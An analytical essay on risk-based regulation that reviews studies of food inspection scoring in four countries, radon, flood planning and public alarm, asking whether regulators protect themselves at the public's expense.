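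Researchers have written much more about the theory and policy of risk-based regulation than about its practice, as *Regulatory Frontlines* noted in 2019. *Why regulators assess risk differently* (Borraz, Beaussier and colleagues, 2022) is an exception, because it studied how inspectors in four countries applied an EU rule. The rule, introduced after BSE, required every member state to inspect food businesses "on a risk basis". The study drew on 50 interviews, a survey and official documents, and found that the four countries had put the rule into practice in very different ways.

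| Country | How inspectors scored a food business | Where the system directed inspections |
|---|---|---|
| England | Up to 117 points for hazard and 55 for compliance and confidence in management | A wide range of businesses |
| Germany | Up to 120 points for hazard and 80 for a long list of items such as staff hygiene and pest control | A wide range, though inspectors often saw small firms as riskier |
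| France | Hazard, multiplied by volume of production, vulnerability of consumers and past compliance | Large producers |
| Netherlands (from 2007, later dropped) | Compliance record only | Businesses with past violations |

Under the French formula, a large producer of high-hazard food for vulnerable customers scores 40 × 4 × 2 × 1 = 320 even with a perfect record. A small producer of equally hazardous food for ordinary customers, with the worst possible record, scores 40 × 1 × 1 × 4 = 160. In England and Germany, the small producer would rank higher.

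Inspectors in several countries used scoring to protect themselves, though against different threats. The French inspectorate devised its system after it was blamed for food scandals, and a representative of the inspectors' union said the score "provided some comfort, including judicially". German inspectors worried about businesses, which could challenge an inspection in court as arbitrary. One remembered owners complaining that "the inspector just does not like my face", and a written list of criteria made such complaints harder to sustain. In England, scoring helped inspectors defend their judgment against businesses and against councillors who put economic growth ahead of strict enforcement.

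The French case is good evidence for the theory because fear of blame encouraged the use of risk scores in a country where risk ideas have otherwise had limited influence. But that fear didn't determine what went into the score. French inspectors relied on hazard largely because they could calculate it in the same way for everyone, whereas an inspector's personal judgment of a manager might look like discrimination. The Dutch left hazard out because they trusted businesses to control it, often through private assurance schemes. That system had problems when the number of inspections fell and few small firms joined the schemes. By 2020 more than half of Dutch food businesses had no current rating. The authority had turned to analysing whole food chains, leaving inspectors to choose which businesses to inspect by what one of them called "gut feeling".

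Inspectors in all four countries told Borraz and colleagues that the EU rule had mainly formalized how they already worked. Anyone who measured risk colonization by counting regulators that call themselves risk-based would count all four and miss how little the rule had changed.

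## Does protecting the regulator come at the public's expense?

Rothstein wrote in CARR's magazine that managing institutional risk can improve public protection if, for example, it encourages regulators to make more robust decisions, but that it can do harm if they manage their own risks "at the expense of societal risks". The abstract of the 2006 article also mentions possible good and bad consequences. Readers often summarize the theory less carefully, as saying that regulators look after themselves and neglect the public. Merkelsen comes close to this, presenting it as a fact that regulators increasingly try to protect their institutions from public criticism.

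Whether an agency protects itself at the public's expense depends largely on whether critics can see the dangers that do the most harm. If they can, an agency that wants to avoid criticism has to deal with those dangers. It also depends on where the agency finds the resources to answer its critics. An agency with new money can answer them without cutting other work, but one with a fixed staff has to reassign inspectors.

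### An invented example

Suppose an agency inspects both fairground rides and small workshops that use a toxic solvent. The solvent kills slowly, and newspapers never mention it. Every 1,000 workshop inspections prevent 40 deaths. Fairground accidents make headlines, but the rides are already well run, so 1,000 inspections there prevent only one death.

After a week of bad press, the head of the agency moves 300 inspections from workshops to fairgrounds. As a result, 12 more people die from the solvent and 0.3 fewer die on rides, a net loss of 11.7 lives. The head is unlikely to be blamed for the 12 deaths, because they look like ordinary illness.

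Scrutiny could also push the agency the other way. Suppose it had always spent those 300 inspections on fairgrounds, and a trade union then published the workshop death records. The agency would move the inspections to the workshops for fear of blame, and this would save 11.7 lives.

The head might also defend the original move as a way to protect the agency's budget. Suppose an angry parliament might otherwise cut that budget, which would mean 500 fewer workshop inspections and 20 more deaths. If moving the 300 inspections is sure to prevent the cut, the move saves lives on average when the chance of a cut without it is above about 59 per cent. The agency would then be protecting the public by protecting itself. But a head who is worried about the budget may easily overestimate the chance of a cut.

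### Radon at work

In 2003 Rothstein described radon, a real hazard similar to the solvent in CARR's magazine. Radon is a natural radioactive gas that can build up inside buildings and cause lung cancer. British workplaces had just under 300 recorded deaths a year. On top of these, the National Radiological Protection Board, which advised the government, estimated that radon at work might cause as many as 250 lung cancers a year. The estimate was controversial, and some people thought the nuclear industry had exaggerated the danger. If the estimate was right and most of the cancers were fatal, radon was nearly doubling the number of workplace deaths.

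The government had been legally required to protect workers from radon since 1985. Reducing the risk cost just over £1,000 per workplace, and employers generally cooperated once they knew about the risk. Yet only about 12,000 of the 150,000 workplaces in England and Wales that might be affected had been tested. Even if all 150,000 had needed the work, the total cost would have been roughly £150 million. If the work had then prevented only half the estimated cancers for 20 years, it would have cost about £60,000 per cancer prevented.

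Rothstein did not attribute this to fear of blame, although it looks like a regulator neglecting the public to protect itself. Most inspectors were generalists who knew little about radon, a gas they could detect only with special equipment. Several bodies shared responsibility, which made it harder to pass on what the experts knew. Inspectors also tended to hold employers more responsible for dangers their work created than for natural ones. Managers earned little credit for working on radon, and one official told him, "There is not a lot of kudos in pushing radon."

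The lack of credit comes closest to institutional risk, but wanting credit is different from fearing blame. Rothstein did not show that inspectors ignored radon in favour of work that would protect the agency, so self-protection is at most an inference here. A conference paper, *National Enforcement of Radon in the Workplace (UK)*, gives a simpler reason: the enforcing authorities lacked the resources to tackle the problem alone. The case does show that a regulator can neglect a deadly hazard for years when the public takes little interest in it. In *Neglected Risk Regulation* (2002), which covers radon and two other regulated risks, Rothstein used the term "institutional attenuation" for the way institutions can dull officials' sense of a danger. He thought much the same had happened with the unenforced BSE controls in abattoirs.

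Ordinary pressure of work can also draw regulators from a serious hazard to a more visible one, even when they give no thought to blame. Baldwin and Black (2016), in *Driving priorities in risk-based regulation*, cite inquiries into mining and chemical disasters which found that inspectors had concentrated on slips and trips rather than explosions. Before the 2008 financial crisis, staff at the Financial Services Authority were busy with the mis-selling of financial products and the aftermath of an insurer's failure, and spent little time on the risk that a big bank would fail, which they thought unlikely.

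### Responding to public alarm

Regulators may also spend too much on hazards that alarm people. The Health and Safety Executive's (HSE's) definition of "societal concerns" is the clearest sign that regulators count threats to institutions when they assess risks. The term covers hazards that could have "adverse repercussions for the institutions responsible for" protecting people, such as Parliament or the government of the day. HSE's typical examples are nuclear power, railway travel and genetic modification. The definition comes from *Reducing risks, protecting people*, which HSE still publishes as an account of how it makes decisions.

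So HSE openly treats damage to institutions as part of the problem, though its examples are Parliament and the government rather than HSE itself. Rothstein went further and connected the concept with HSE's own reputation, as in the case of the children's activity centres, but this is his interpretation of the motive. He gave no evidence that HSE took inspectors away from deadlier work to deal with the centres.

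Two of his other examples have even less evidence behind them. He mentioned in a single sentence, without figures, that local authorities had removed hanging baskets although there had been no accidents, and that caesarean rates had risen although there were fewer legal claims against the National Health Service. He offered both as signs that organizations may misjudge the risks to themselves. The councils' motive is an inference, and removing the baskets left the public no less protected. The caesarean example could show the opposite of misjudgment. If doctors operated more often to avoid being sued, and it worked, one would expect claims to fall as operations rose. Changes in mothers' ages or preferences could also have raised the rate, so the rise doesn't show that doctors were protecting themselves.

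Demeritt and colleagues describe two cases from food regulation. In one, Britain banned meat from cattle over thirty months old from the food supply after the BSE crisis. By 2005 the ban cost a great deal and improved safety very little, but the Food Standards Agency still held an extensive consultation before relaxing it. The agency may have wanted political cover, and it may also have thought that people who had been misled about beef deserved a say. It did relax the ban, though, which a regulator concerned only with protecting itself would have had less reason to do.

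In the other case, undeclared horsemeat had turned up in beef products. The Environment Minister, until then a great supporter of deregulation, pressed the agency to make producers and retailers test all their processed beef, regardless of the risk. If anyone was protecting themselves, it was probably the government, since the pressure came from a minister. Even that is an inference, because customers have good reason to want to know which animal they are eating, even if the meat is safe. Neither case includes an estimate of what the money or staff time could have achieved elsewhere.

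### Planning for future floods

*Adaptive and risk-based approaches to climate change and the management of uncertainty* (Kuklicke and Demeritt, 2016), a study of how English flood planners allowed for climate change, provides better evidence about motive. It draws on policy documents and on interviews with six scientists and 12 officials in the summer of 2011. Three of the officials set policy, and the other nine put it into practice and had to defend the results in public.

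Scientists had little confidence in estimates of how much climate change would increase river floods. In 2000 the government suggested that planners might test the effect of adding up to 20 per cent to peak river flows. One senior official recalled that people had done nothing about climate change. In 2006 the environment department therefore ordered planners to add 20 per cent to the peak flow of every river after 2025.

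The senior official called the figure "very shaky" but better than nothing, and knew that newer projections reached 50 per cent in some areas. Only two of the nine local officials could say anything about where the figure came from. They liked it because it was the same everywhere and they could point to the guidance if anyone challenged them. One council official wanted to treat every place the same so he would have an answer if a councillor asked why a particular town was not on the list.

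In this case a rule that protected officials from criticism probably helped the public, because it added climate change to plans that had left it out. But the rule also discouraged officials from asking whether the number was right for their river. If the true increase is 50 per cent, the river will peak at 750, and defences designed for 600 may be too low.

In coastal planning, by contrast, scientists were more confident about sea levels, so the government kept refining its guidance and set different allowances for different regions. Planners worked to different timetables and used whichever version was current. As a result, plans for the Welsh side of the Severn Estuary assumed that the sea would rise by 1,000 millimetres by 2100, while a plan for the English side assumed 500. A difference of a few centimetres could change how many homes counted as at risk, and therefore whether a stretch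 of coast seemed worth defending.

Local officials had to explain such differences at public meetings, where, one of them said, people "can become quite nasty about it". According to Kuklicke and Demeritt, they responded by playing down the uncertainty, although the plans were partly meant to get people to discuss it. National officials had kept updating the guidance partly to manage an institutional risk of their own, damage to their reputation for sound science, and the updates exposed local officials to more criticism.

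The officials described their fear of criticism in their own words, so their motive is better documented than in the other cases. The effect on the public is less clear, because the study did not estimate how many homes would flood under different allowances. Kuklicke and Demeritt also mention the dredging planned for the Somerset Levels after the 2014 floods. Some people may have lost out in that case, because the dredging was likely to increase the risk of tidal flooding in the town of Bridgwater. They blame the plan on a "panicked Prime Minister" facing re-election, but they are inferring his motive.

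### Does public anxiety deserve some weight?

So far this section has mostly counted every death equally. The main objection is that the public doesn't, and may be right not to. Mansfield (2003), in *Gauging Societal Concerns*, points out that choice, dread, mistrust and moral outrage affect which risks people will tolerate. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* adds that society may want to control risks that offend its sense of fairness. A parent puts a child on a fairground ride believing that somebody has checked it, and a death there betrays that trust. A regulator that gives such a death extra weight may be doing what the public wants, even if it also avoids bad headlines.

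This is a good objection, so a response to public anxiety is not in itself evidence of self-protection. But the objection doesn't justify every such response. In the invented example, 100 workshop inspections prevent 40 times as many deaths as 100 fairground inspections, so moving inspectors to the fairgrounds is worthwhile only if one death on a ride counts for more than 40 deaths from the solvent. Many people would give a death on a ride some extra weight, but probably few would give it that much.

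A regulator also has to decide whose anxiety counts. HSE's *Taking account of societal concerns about risk* stresses that different groups in society often have conflicting concerns. The workshop employees might be just as anxious as the parents if they knew about the solvent. A regulator can deal with this partly by deciding in advance how much weight to give to dread or unfairness and applying that weight to every hazard, including those that don't threaten its reputation. If it adds the extra weight only once it is in trouble, self-protection becomes a more plausible explanation.

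### How could a study separate the motives?

The two motives are hard to tell apart because they often lead to the same action. Baldwin and Black report that Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency made odour one of its priorities because so many people complained about it. The agency could have done this to give people cleaner air or to stop the complaints. The Dutch environmental regulator gave separate scores for "social impacts", a category for issues that were prominent in politics and the media. These scores make it easier to see how much publicity counted, but they don't show why the regulator cared about it.

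A study could look for an event that changes how much blame a regulator faces without changing the danger or the public's anxiety about it. Suppose that after an accident, an agency adds about 60 fairground inspections a year in England and about 60 in Scotland. An English court then rules that families can't sue the agency over rides it failed to inspect, while Scottish courts still allow such claims. If the agency drops 50 of the extra inspections in England but only 10 in Scotland, fear of being sued probably explains about 40 of the English ones. The researchers would need to survey parents in both countries to check that their anxiety had changed by about the same amount. They would also need to check that the agency's English budget had not been cut.

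Researchers have already tested rival explanations of what regulators do. In *Explaining risk regulation regimes*, Hood, Rothstein and colleagues (1999) compared the British state's handling of four hazards, including radon in homes and dangerous dogs, with what they would expect from a "minimal feasible response". Hood and Rothstein later took a model in which organizations respond to outside pressure in stages and tested it against two competing hypotheses. A study of whether a regulator's self-protection harms the public would also have to estimate how many deaths the extra fairground inspections prevented and how many the same inspectors would have prevented in the workshops.
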